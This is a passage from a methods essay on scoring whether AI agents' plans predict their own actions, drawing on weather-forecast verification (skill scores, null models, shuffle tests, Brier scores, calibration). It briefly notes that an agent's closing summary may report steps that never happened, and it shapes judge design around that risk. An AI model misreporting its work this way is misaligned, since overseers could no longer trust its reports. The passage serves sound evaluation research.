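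Other studies report similar agreement on small, separate items. In *ClawTrack* (2026), which grades agents turn by turn, a Claude Opus 4.8 judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with expert graders, who reached 0.87 with one another. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for single subgoals, but whenever a person marked a case as ambiguous, the researchers counted it as agreement with the judge. This inflates the figure by counting the cases a judge is most likely to get wrong as agreement.

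*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* cites earlier work on web agents which found that rules underestimate success, because they reject valid routes, while model judges often overestimate it. The adherence judge, by contrast, seems to report too many faults, perhaps because its prompt tells it to be critical. A judge's leniency may depend a good deal on its instructions, so researchers should measure it for the prompt they use.

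Even a small bias can matter for rare commitments. Suppose a judge recognises every true hit but also marks 5% of misses as hits. This hardly changes the recorded rate for a routine commitment such as C1. C4, the repair in `locale_table.json`, is the plan's most informative commitment. Its true rate is 5%, but the recorded rate would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%, so about half of the recorded hits would be false.

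C4 names a file, so a rule can grade it. It is probably best to use rules for commitments about tools, files, counts, order and absence, and a model judge only for subgoals that a rule can't capture. The judge should see one frozen commitment at a time, with the calls and their results, and should cite the call that shows whether the commitment was kept. It should not see the agent's closing summary, which may report steps that never happened. When Oota and colleagues used a model judge for plan adherence, they never let a model judge its own runs, and they told the judge not to infer that a step had happened just because the task succeeded.

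A researcher can test the judge before relying on it. Judges that read agents' traces can overlook a wrong value passed to the right tool, a fault *BabelJudge* (2026) calls "argument blindness". The paper tests for such faults by deliberately damaging a good trace. For the date-parsing task, a researcher could copy a trace in which the agent edits the locale table, change the file to `parser.py` in the call and its result, and see whether the judge changes its verdict on where the repair was made. People should also grade a random sample of commitments without knowing the judge's verdict or whether the agent could see the plan.

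## How many correct predictions chance and routine produce

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May he had rated conditions in each of 18 districts as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Most ratings covered eight hours. Murphy (1996) gives the totals in *The Finley Affair*.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
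|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published these results, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado.

Finley's tornado forecasts did beat chance, though. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts but occurred in only 51 of all 2,803 cases, so 100 forecasts made at random would have been right about 100 × 51/2,803 ≈ 1.8 times. Gilbert subtracted these chance hits and attributed the rest to "skill in inference", which may be the first use of the word "skill" in this sense.

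A plan description can score high by predicting routine steps, just as a forecast of no tornado is right on most days. An agent that says it will open the main source file and leave the tests alone will usually be right, whatever the task.

### The skill formula

Forecasters now define skill as the share of the possible improvement over a null model that a forecast achieves:

skill = (score − null score) / (perfect score − null score).

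A skill of 0 means the forecast did as well as the null model, 1 means it was perfect, and a negative value means it did worse than the null model.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who also replied to Finley in 1884, interpreted such numbers by imagining that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and that the rest were random. He calculated what share of infallible predictions would give the observed results, and for Finley's forecasts it was 0.523. The general formula has a similar meaning. If a share *s* of predictions is perfect and the rest do only as well as the null model, the expected score is *s* × perfect score + (1 − *s*) × null score. Solving for *s* gives the skill.

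In the date-parsing example, the base rates add up to 4.2 expected hits out of six. The agent got five, so its raw score is 83%, but its skill is (5 − 4.2) / (6 − 4.2) ≈ 0.44.

Even 0.44 is generous, because 4.2 is an average and routine runs vary around it. If the commitments were independent, routine alone would match at least five of the six statements in 39% of runs. A single run with five matches is therefore weak evidence of foresight.

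The single figure also doesn't show where the hits came from. The five more routine commitments have 4.15 expected hits and five actual ones, so their skill is 1. C4, the prediction that the repair will go in `locale_table.json`, has a skill of (0 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ −0.05. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle made this complaint about Finley's percentage in 1888, objecting to averaging two kinds of forecast. By Doolittle's method, skill explained 92.3% of Finley's success with tornado forecasts and 14.7% of his success with his other forecasts. Doolittle thought correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". That seems too harsh for a summary figure, but researchers should at least report routine and unusual commitments separately.

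Skill is also unstable when the null score is close to perfect. For example, a plan containing only C1, C2 and C5 has 2.75 expected hits out of three. Three hits give a skill of 1, while two give (2 − 2.75) / (3 − 2.75) = −3. Calculating one skill from the total actual and expected hits over many tasks is better than averaging the skills of individual plans.

The choice of null model can change the sign of a skill score. Finley's skill relative to never forecasting a tornado is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) ≈ −0.86. But CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, reports a 36% improvement over random chance, where "chance" means forecasting tornadoes as often as Finley did but on random occasions. Both figures are correct, so a report that an agent's plans "beat chance" means little unless the researcher names the null model.

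### Null models from weak to strong

A null model should be easy to produce. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, part of a training course for weather forecasters, describes the usual standard of comparison as a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, scored on the same data as the forecast under test. There are at least four candidate null models for agents.

| Null model | How it predicts | What beating it shows |
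|---|---|---|
| Random tools | Every tool is equally likely at every call | The plan names tools that are of some use |
| Tool frequencies | Tools appear as often as in the agent's earlier runs | The plan contains more than the agent's favourite tools |
| Usual workflow | The agent takes the steps that are normal for this type of task | The plan contains something about this task beyond its type |
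| Shuffled plans | The agent's plan for another task stands in for its plan for this one | The agent's plans differ in ways that match the differences between its runs |

A baseline that picks tools at random is easy to beat on most predictions, but not all. If an agent has ten tools and makes 30 calls, a random sequence includes any given tool with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. The prediction "I will use the search tool" is therefore almost certain to come true by chance, while "My first call will be a search" would come true only 10% of the time.

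If 40% of the agent's earlier tool calls were searches, a null model that uses tool frequencies gives the second statement a 40% chance instead of 10%, and the plan earns less credit for it. These frequencies correspond to what meteorologists call climatology, the long-term average for a place. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, says that random chance is usually not the best comparison and that climatology may be a better one.

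Frequencies still leave out the order of the steps, so a plan can outscore them by describing what any programmer would do. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents often follow a default workflow without being told to, and the third null model accounts for this. It can be a table of base rates, like the one for the date-parsing example, or a standard plan that a researcher writes once for each type of task. Predicting that the agent will repeat what it did on its last task of the same type takes even less work. Meteorologists call this method persistence, and it is hard to beat when the weather changes slowly.

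Beating all four null models doesn't show that the agent has special knowledge of itself, because another model that reads the same task might beat them too.

### Which runs are comparable?

An agent's skill score depends on which earlier runs are used to calculate the base rates. H. A. Hazen raised this problem in 1887, when he distinguished the chance of a tornado on any day of the year from the chance on one of about 50 days when tornadoes are very likely. C4 has a base rate of 0.05 among repairs of similar bugs in the repository, but the rate might be 0.40 among repairs of bugs that mention month names. Using the higher rate would raise the expected number of hits from 4.2 to 4.55 and lower the agent's skill from 0.44 to 0.31.

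A narrower group of comparable runs makes the null model stronger but leaves fewer runs to estimate it from. If one of 20 comparable runs edited the locale table, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 0.1% to 25%. Even at the upper end, the expected number of hits would rise only to 4.4, so this uncertainty hardly affects the total, though it greatly affects any claim about C4 alone.

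JWGFVR warns that pooling unlike samples can lead to overestimates of skill. Suppose an agent runs the test suite in 90% of code repairs and 10% of documentation tasks, and a researcher studies equal numbers of each. The pooled base rate is 50%. The agent says "I will run the tests" before every repair and "I will not run the tests" before every documentation task, so it is right 90% of the time and appears to have a skill of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Measured against the rate for each type of task, its skill is 0, because its predictions depend only on the type of task.

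The base rates should also come from other tasks, not from the runs under test. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 for using the historical frequency of an event instead of its frequency during the forecast period. Murphy agrees, because a forecaster who recognises that the period will be unusual gets no credit for it if the base rate comes from that period. In the three-arm example, the agent repaired the locale table in 55% of the runs in which it could not see the plan. A researcher who used those runs as the base rate would find no skill in C4, although only 5% of comparable repairs are in that file.

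### Shuffling plans between tasks

The climatologist Wladimir Köppen tested whether forecasts contain any information by checking whether different weather followed different forecasts. He compared two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. When the forecasts were made a month ahead, cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so they contained almost no information. For the daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

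In a shuffle test, the researcher scores each plan against its own trace and against the traces of other tasks. If the agent's plans fit the other traces just as well as their own, the plans contain no usable information about their tasks.

In this invented example, the agent repairs four bugs in the same repository and makes six commitments in each plan. Each cell gives the number of hits when a grader checks the plan in that row against the trace in that column.

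| Plan for | French dates | Time zones | Currency | CSV export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French dates | **5** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Time zones | 4 | **5** | 3 | 4 |
| Currency | 4 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| CSV export | 3 | 4 | 4 | **6** |

With every plan matched to its own task, the total is 5 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 20 hits out of 24 predictions. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the four plans with the four traces, including the correct one. Each cell appears in a quarter of these pairings, so the average total is the sum of all the cells divided by four, or 64/4 = 16. The skill is (20 − 16) / (24 − 16) = 0.5.

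To see how often shuffling would do as well, the researcher calculates the total hits for all 24 pairings of plans with tasks. Only the correct pairing reaches 20, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the smallest possible with four tasks. The next best pairing swaps the plans for French dates and currency and gets 19 hits, so those two plans are nearly interchangeable. Much of the agent's apparent foresight comes from the plan for the CSV export, which gets six hits on its own task and at most four on any other.

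The average of 16 hits includes the correct pairing, which raises it when there are so few tasks. If the researcher uses only the 12 wrong pairs of plan and trace, the average is 3.67 hits per plan, or 14.67 for four plans, and the skill is 0.57. The difference shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Either figure is acceptable if the researcher says which it is.

A shuffle accounts better than a table of base rates for plans worded so cautiously that they fit almost any run, and for runs so long that they fit almost any plan. Every shuffled pairing uses each plan once and each trace once, as the correct pairing does, so these plans and runs can't make the correct pairing score unusually high.

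A plan can easily match its own trace better than traces from other tasks if the tasks have little in common. A plan that names `parser.py` will fail on every repository without that file, and the agent may have learned the name from the task description. The tasks should therefore be of the same type and, if possible, from the same repository. If the repositories differ, the researcher can replace file names with roles, such as "the file that the error message names", before checking plans against other traces.

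### A published permutation test

Oota and colleagues ran a shuffle test on their models' choices among four planning modes, such as working through a single sequence of steps or trying out several candidate plans. They had already run every task in every mode, so they knew whether each choice had succeeded.

They compared this with a task-blind null model, which keeps the number of times the model chose each mode but ignores which tasks it chose them for. If *N* is the number of tasks, *n*ₚ the number for which the model chose mode *p*, and *S*(*p*) the success rate of that mode over all the tasks, the null score is

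(1/*N*) Σ *n*ₚ *S*(*p*).

For example, a model might choose one mode for 60% of tasks and another for the remaining 40%. If the first mode succeeds on 50% of all tasks and the second on 40%, the null score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46. The model's choices show some fit to individual tasks only if they score above 0.46.

The models preferred some modes overall, but their choices did not reliably fit individual tasks better than those general preferences did. Oota and colleagues tested this by shuffling the choices across tasks 5,000 times for each of ten combinations of benchmark and model. The real choices scored between 2.5 percentage points below and 0.9 points above the null score from the shuffled choices, and the smallest one-sided p-value was 0.094. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72.1% of tasks with the modes it chose, compared with a null score of 74.5%.

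Oota and colleagues specified this test after seeing their main results, which is less worrying for a negative finding than for a positive one. A bigger limitation is that the four modes may all suit much the same tasks. If so, even a perfect judge of modes would gain little. Running the best single mode three times generally solved about as many tasks as choosing the best of the four modes for each task with hindsight.

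The test also concerns the choice of a mode and measures whether the task succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the trace matched the steps the plan predicted. A model could choose modes blindly and still correctly name the file it was about to edit. The same procedure would work for step predictions if it counted correct predictions instead of successful tasks.

### The order score that chance produces

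Order scores need their own null model. Suppose an agent goes through all four phases of a plan in random order. The table groups the 24 possible orders by the order score of Liu and colleagues.

| Longest set in the planned order | Order score | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 phases | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 phases | 0.75 | 9 |
| 2 phases | 0.50 | 13 |
| 1 phase | 0.25 | 1 |

Only the planned order scores 1, and only its exact reverse scores 0.25. An order scores 0.75 if moving one phase would restore the planned order. Each of the four phases can move to three other places, which makes 12 moves. These count each of the three swaps of neighbouring phases twice, because moving either phase gives the same order, so they produce nine different orders. The other 13 orders score 0.50.

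The expected length is (4 × 1 + 3 × 9 + 2 × 13 + 1 × 1) / 24 = 58/24 ≈ 2.42 phases, which gives an average order score of about 0.60. Ten of the 24 orders, or 42%, score at least 0.75. An agent with a score of 0.75 therefore has an order skill of only (0.75 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604) ≈ 0.37.

The chance level also falls as plans get longer. It is 0.75 for two phases, 0.67 for three and 0.52 for six, so a shorter plan will tend to score higher on order even if neither plan predicts better than chance.

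Random order is too weak a null model when some orders are impossible. Under the phase definitions of Liu and colleagues, only navigation can be out of place when all four phases occur. That leaves four possible orders, of which one scores 1 and three score 0.75, so placing navigation at random gives an average of 0.81. A score of 0.75 is therefore the lowest possible, although it looks moderately good compared with random order.

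In one experiment, Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before writing a reproduction test, reversing two phases of the standard plan. An agent that ignored the change and worked in the standard order would get an order score of 0.75, which could be mistaken for partial compliance. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the issues it resolved, and its traces show that it tended to reproduce the bug first. If the phase definitions stayed the same, an agent that obeyed could not have scored higher either, because its new test would have come after the patch and counted as validation, leaving reproduction missing. None of the models averaged more than 0.75.

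### Why kappa suits two graders better than a plan and a trace

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between two graders for chance. Meteorologists use it to score forecasts, under the name Heidke skill score, and it gives the 36% for Finley. It is less suited to comparing a plan with a trace, because Finley made an explicit forecast for every district and period, while an agent's plan predicts some steps and leaves the rest out.

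Kappa is useless when calculated only over a plan's commitments, because every commitment is a "yes" prediction. If five out of six come true, the observed agreement is 5/6. The agreement expected by chance is also 5/6, because six "yes" answers would match five of the six outcomes in any order. Kappa is therefore 0, and it would also be 0 if one or four came true. If all six come true, the formula gives 0/0.

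Alternatively, a researcher can list possible steps and treat every step the plan leaves out as a "no". Kappa then depends on the length of the list. Suppose the plan names six steps, five of them occur, and the agent also takes two listed steps that the plan did not name. If the list has ten steps, kappa is 0.35. If the researcher adds 90 steps that nobody would have expected, such as deleting the repository, kappa rises to 0.75, although neither the plan nor the run has changed. Two graders who judge the same set of items don't have this problem, since the set is fixed before they start.

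Kappa is also very noisy when a step is very common, even if a questionnaire makes the agent answer "yes" or "no" each time. Suppose that over 100 tasks the agent predicts in 95 cases that it will edit a source file, and it edits one in 95 cases, though not necessarily the same ones. If none of the five predicted exceptions is real, the predictions are right in 90 cases and kappa is −0.05. If two of the five are real, the predictions are right in 94 cases and kappa is 0.37. It is reasonable for the exceptions to matter most, because the agent can't predict them by assuming that every task follows the usual routine. But here a difference of two exceptions in 100 tasks moves the result from worse than chance to moderately good.

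Kappa also treats its two inputs alike and estimates chance agreement from the same sample it scores. This makes sense for two graders, since neither is the standard for the other. A plan, however, is scored against a trace, and earlier runs can supply the chance level. The skill formula with external base rates is therefore better for scoring plans, with kappa best kept for comparing graders.

### Commitments from one plan are not independent trials

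Twenty plans with six commitments apiece contain 120 predictions, but they don't provide as much evidence as 120 separate tasks, because one problem can cause several misses in the same plan. If the test software won't start, the agent may miss both C3, running the failing test first, and C6, running the full suite at the end. If it has misunderstood the bug, it may open the wrong file, edit the wrong file and run the wrong test.

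Dependence doesn't affect the expected number of hits. The base rates in the date-parsing example add up to 4.2 whether or not the steps go together. It does affect how far the number of hits varies, and therefore how surprising a good score is. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several members of a household. If each plan has *m* commitments, and the average correlation between the outcomes of two commitments from the same plan is *ρ*, the effective number of predictions is the total divided by

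1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With six commitments and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the 120 predictions carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. For a hit rate of 80%, this raises the standard error from 3.7 to about 5.8 percentage points. The larger error could easily cast doubt on a result that looked clearly better than routine.

Running one task ten times gives a good estimate of how often the agent keeps to its plan for that task, but it gives almost no information about the agent's plans for other tasks.

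The simplest remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis. To calculate a confidence interval, a researcher can repeatedly resample whole tasks with replacement, keeping each task's commitments and runs together, and recalculate the skill each time. A shuffle test should likewise move whole plans. Moving single commitments would break up the groups that succeed or fail together, so the shuffled totals would vary too little and the real total would look more impressive than it is.

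## Probability forecasts scored over repeated runs

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing example gives an 80% chance that it will make the repair in `locale_table.json` (C4), and then edits `parser.py` instead. The forecast may still have been right, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. A single run can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Yes-or-no predictions have a different problem. If the agent makes the repair in the locale table in 70% of its runs, "I will edit the locale table" is right 70% of the time, and no mixture of yes and no answers does better. Even an agent that knew its own habits perfectly would still be wrong in three runs out of ten. If the researcher asks for a probability instead, the agent can answer 70%, and repeated runs can show whether that is about right.

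### How much runs differ

In Yagubyan's 1,140 traces of models from 2024 and 2025, repeated runs agreed more on the sequence of tools (0.87) than on the arguments (0.69). To compare two sequences, Yagubyan counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. Two runs of five calls that differ in one call score 0.8. Argument consistency, the share of arguments that two calls at the same position have in common, fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

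Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% first diverged within two steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so two steps made up most of a typical run.

Newer and longer measurements don't suggest that the problem is going away. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on customer-service tasks and on research tasks that require browsing and handling files. The agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a varying order. This suggests that, in plan forecasts, commitments about order will be less certain than commitments about tools. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

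Even the length of a run is hard to predict in software repair. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 issues. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 18% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5 and 69% for Llama 3.1 70B. A prediction such as "I will finish within 30 steps" therefore needs a probability more than most other predictions do.

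Small differences can split runs very early. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 software-repair runs, compared them token by token, and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of the trace. This happened even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words but doesn't in practice, partly because of rounding in the hardware. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens, then wrote in one run that it would search for a certain class and in the other that it would check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

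Different words can describe the same step, so these figures overstate the uncertainty about a plan. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured actions instead by drawing 32 responses at each of 64 decision points. At 41 of these points, all 32 responses led to the same action. Most steps may therefore be nearly certain, with the variation concentrated in a few.

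The newest models may produce more consistent results. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly modify a web application, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8. But three runs is a small sample, and runs with similar grades may have taken quite different steps.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

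Let *p* be the forecast probability of a step, and let *y* be 1 if the step happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)².

The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the step happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. Suppose the step has a true probability *q*. The expected Brier score is

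*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* < *q* and positive when *p* > *q*, so the minimum is again at *p* = *q*.

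Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would score better by claiming false certainty.

Researchers should use a proper score, even though a language model that answers a single question may gain nothing from a better score and so may not need an incentive to be honest. An improper score would make an overconfident model look better than an accurate one. If a developer later trained a model on that score, the training would also teach the model to exaggerate.

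The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the agent gives a 99% chance that it will leave the test files alone (C5) and then edits one, its Brier score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is 4.6. If it gives a 100% chance, its Brier score is 1, but its logarithmic score is infinite, which no number of good forecasts can offset. A researcher who uses the logarithmic score should therefore restrict forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99% and tell the agent the range beforehand.

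### Ten runs of the date-parsing task

In another invented result, the agent gives C4 a probability of 0.8. It then does the task ten times without seeing its plan, and makes the repair in the locale table in seven of those runs. Its average Brier score is 0.7 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.028 + 0.192 = 0.22. The table compares this score with the scores for forecasting the base rate of 0.05 and for the best single forecast possible.

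| Forecast for C4 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 0.05 | 0.6325 | 2.11 |
| Agent, 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Best possible, 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The agent's skill on the Brier score is (0.6325 − 0.22) / 0.6325 ≈ 0.65, with the base rate as the null model and zero error as the perfect score. But a forecaster could reach zero error only by knowing in advance which three runs would go the other way. Measured against the best possible forecast, the agent's skill is (0.6325 − 0.22) / (0.6325 − 0.21) ≈ 0.98. The corresponding figures for the logarithmic score are 0.70 and 0.98.

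However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The true rate could easily be 80%, which would make the forecast exactly right. It could also be 50%, since a step with that rate would occur in at least seven of ten runs 17% of the time. At a true rate of 50%, the agent's skill against the best possible forecast would be only 0.56. A researcher would need 84 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

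Comparisons between agents are just as unreliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared pairs on only three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They measured the quality of the finished work, but a ranking of agents by their forecasts for a single task would have the same problem.

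### The noise ceiling

A noise ceiling is the best score a perfect forecaster could reach. For C4 it is a skill of about 0.67, on a scale where 1 means zero error, so the agent's 0.65 is close to the maximum. Without knowing the ceiling, a reader might conclude that the agent had missed a third of what could be predicted.

Variation between runs adds *q*(1 − *q*) to the expected Brier score, however often the agent repeats the task. The score is also limited by error in the measured rate, which shrinks with more runs. If a researcher compares the forecast with the measured rate instead of with single runs, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* after *n* runs, or 0.021 for ten runs at a rate of 70%. The agent's squared error on C4 was (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, which is smaller than a perfect forecaster's expected error.

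The figure of 0.21 for the best possible forecast is also slightly too low, because it uses the rate from the same ten runs. A perfect forecaster would know the true rate but not how these runs would turn out. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* contains a formula that corrects for this. It uses the pairs of different runs in the sample to estimate the chance that two runs disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, or 47%. For a yes-or-no step, half of this figure estimates *q*(1 − *q*), which gives 0.233. The agent's score of 0.22 is better than that, so its skill would be just above 1, which means that ten runs can't distinguish the forecast from a perfect one.

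When forecasts cover many tasks, researchers often report the correlation between forecast and measured rates, which also has a ceiling. Suppose the true rates average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. With one run per task, even a perfect forecaster's correlation with the outcomes would be only √(0.04 / 0.25) = 0.40. With ten runs per task, the ceiling rises to √(0.04 / 0.061) ≈ 0.81. A correlation of 0.35 would therefore be excellent with one run per task but poor with ten.

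Blandfort and Pawar calculated such ceilings by simulating the random error in their measured rates. They excluded cases where a model's behaviour was too noisy or too constant for anyone to predict how it varied. In the remaining cases, models that had seen the exact test questions typically reached about 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain their poor self-predictions.

Grading can also add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, measures grading noise separately from variation between runs. Across three complete reruns of GPT-5.4, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. When a model judge graded a fixed set of GPT-5.4 traces three times (in a slightly different setup), the standard deviation was 0.95 points. Commitments that a rule can check have no grading noise.

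### Calibration across many forecasts

If a forecaster is calibrated, events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that this match must hold at every level of confidence at once. A researcher can check this with one run per task if there are many tasks, because the forecasts are grouped by stated probability.

Suppose an agent makes 100 forecasts at 90%, of which 72 come true, and 100 at 60%, of which 61 come true. Its errors are 18 and 1 percentage points. The average error weighted by the number of forecasts, called the expected calibration error, is 9.5 points. The agent is overconfident only about the steps it considers most certain, which matters to a user who skims a plan and checks only the doubtful parts.

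A forecaster could be well calibrated over many repairs without foreseeing where any particular repair will go, by giving C4's base rate of 5% every time. That forecaster would still give 5% when the bug concerned French month names. The Brier score penalises this, because a 5% forecast scores badly in the rare cases where the repair does go in the locale table.

Rabanser and colleagues found the same distinction in agents' confidence that they had solved a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. But on the research tasks, confidence did not get noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the most recent models it got worse.

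These results may not carry over to forecasts of steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as its chance of eventual success, because several actions may be equally correct at any given point. A plan forecast is instead scored on which action the agent takes, whether or not that action is correct. An agent could expect to succeed without knowing which of several correct actions it will take. It could also be sure of its next step and have no idea whether it will finish the task, because some actions have no bearing on success, as *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) points out.

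### Two routes that never mix

Suppose the agent has two ways to fix the date bug and uses each in half of its runs. On route A, it edits `locale_table.json` and rebuilds the cached month names. On route B, it edits `parser.py` and runs a type checker. It never combines steps from the two routes.

If a researcher asks about the four steps separately, the right forecast for each is 50%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and each has the best attainable Brier score, 0.25. Yet they leave out the most useful fact about the agent, which is that only two of the 16 possible combinations of outcomes ever happen. A reader who treated the steps as independent would give a total probability of 87.5% to combinations that never occur.

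Yes-or-no commitments fail here as well. A plan to edit the locale table and rebuild the cache gets two hits in half of the runs and none in the other half. A plan to edit the locale table and run the type checker gets exactly one hit every time. Both average one hit out of two, although the agent follows the first plan in half of the runs and never follows the second.

A joint forecast solves the problem by assigning probabilities to whole routes, about 50% each to A and B and almost nothing to any other. Four separate forecasts of 50% receive a total logarithmic penalty of 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.77 per run, while the joint forecast receives about ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

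Conditional questions achieve the same thing and are easier to ask. The researcher first asks how likely the agent is to edit the locale table, and then how likely it is to rebuild the cache if it does and if it doesn't. The probability of a sequence of steps is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the logarithmic penalties add up to the penalty for the joint forecast. An agent that knows its two routes receives a penalty of 0.69 on the first question and almost none on the others. A question is void if its condition doesn't arise, as with conditional commitments. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) uses an extreme form of this approach, training agents to predict their next tool call from everything that has happened so far. These forecasts should be much easier to make than a plan, because the agent already knows which branch it is on.

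Asking about every combination would be impractical for a long plan, but probably unnecessary. In an example from *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), a household agent had to find a spray bottle and put it in a cabinet. Seven of eight runs took the same route past a countertop and a dresser. The eighth looked at the toilet instead of the dresser, and all eight ended the same way. One question about the dresser and one about what follows would cover nearly all the uncertainty. A researcher can find such branches with a few trial runs. In the date example, if the four steps were independent, three runs in a row would follow pure routes only 0.2% of the time.

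### Uncertainty about the task or about itself

The agent could give C4 an 80% chance for two reasons. It may be 80% sure that the fault is in the locale table, and certain to make the repair there if so. Or it may have located the fault but expect to make the repair in the locale table in 80% of its runs, because changing the parser would also work.

Repeated runs of one task help distinguish the two readings. The repository is the same in every run, so under the first reading the agent should edit the locale table either every time or never. Under the second, it should do so in about eight runs out of ten. Edits in seven runs out of ten would suggest that at least part of the uncertainty is about the agent's own choices. Over many tasks, both readings give an average Brier score of 0.16 if the forecasts are accurate, but the noise ceilings differ. Someone who had already read the repository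 could average 0 in the first case but no better than 0.16 in the second.

The two kinds of uncertainty can also affect each other. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) lists an underspecified request, the choice of tool and the choice of arguments as separate sources of an agent's uncertainty. But Yagubyan's agents varied their arguments most on vague requests, so doubt about what the user wants can show up as variation between runs.

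It makes sense to ask both "How likely is it that the fault is in the locale table?" and "If it is, in how many of 100 runs would you repair it there?" *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does something similar to the first question. It uses a separate probe to elicit the probability that the task can properly be completed, and the acting agent never uses the answer.

Answers to the second question may be unreliable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, and none did so reliably without a random-number tool. In a related game whose payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 chose the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Each option was chosen 50% of the time overall only because Foster had listed each one first in half of the trials. An agent that gives routes A and B equal chances might likewise always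 take whichever the task description mentions first. Its 50% would fairly express indifference between the routes but would be a bad forecast of which one it takes. Researchers should therefore calculate rates separately for each exact wording of a task, because pooled rates can make a fixed habit look like variation.

Describing a probability and acting on it seem to be separate abilities. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B could judge well which bias had produced a series of coin flips, but could not produce flips with a given bias. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. This failure might not transfer to plan forecasts, which ask models to report a probability rather than follow one. But Mehta also found that agents'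 stated confidence identified their wrong answers little better than chance, while disagreement between repeated runs did noticeably better.

A researcher can also infer a forecast from how often a prediction appears across repeated plans. If ten copies of the agent each write a plan and eight name the locale table, the implied forecast is 80%. Scoring the implied and stated forecasts on the same runs would show whether the agent's stated probabilities add any information beyond the variation in its plans.

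## Making specific predictions worth more than vague ones

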